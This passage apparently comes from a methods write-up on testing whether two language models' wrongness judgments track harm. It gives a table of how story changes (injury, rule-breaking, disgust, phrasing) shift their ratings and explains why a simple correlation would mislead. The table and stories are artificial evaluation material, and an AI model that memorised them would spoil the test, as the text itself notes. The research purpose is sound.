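| Change to the story | Model A: wrongness | Model A: harm | Model B: wrongness | Model B: harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No injury → hospital | +2.4 | +4.8 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Fires allowed → forbidden | +1.3 | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Dry leaves → rotting meat | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Neutral sentence added | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
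| Largest gap between phrasings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Model A passes, so its judgments track harm in stories of this kind. Breaking a rule adds 1.3 points to the wrongness rating but hardly changes the harm rating, so the judgments also depend on something other than harm. That would count against applying the strong form of dyadic morality to this model.

Model B also responds to the injury and meets the first condition. But rotting meat affects its verdict slightly more than a tenant's hospital stay does, and a change of phrasing has nearly as large an effect. Its harm ratings also rise with disgust and rule-breaking, so they seem to be another measure of general badness.

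If we only correlated the two ratings, we would wrongly conclude that Model B's judgments track harm better than Model A's. Across the eight versions, averaged over phrasings, harm and wrongness ratings correlate at 0.90 for Model A and 0.96 for Model B.

Other results would point to different failures. If the injury raised the harm rating but not the wrongness rating, the model would be detecting the harm without using it to judge wrongness. If the injury raised neither rating, the model might have missed the detail, and asking it what happened to the tenant could check this. If the injury raised the wrongness rating only when the rules forbade fires, the model would be treating harm as something that makes rule-breaking worse, but not as wrong in itself.

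Passing the test would not show that a model judges as people do unless people also rated the same stories, with each person seeing only one version of each. The researchers should also keep some stories unpublished, because later models could learn the published ones and pass by recognising them.
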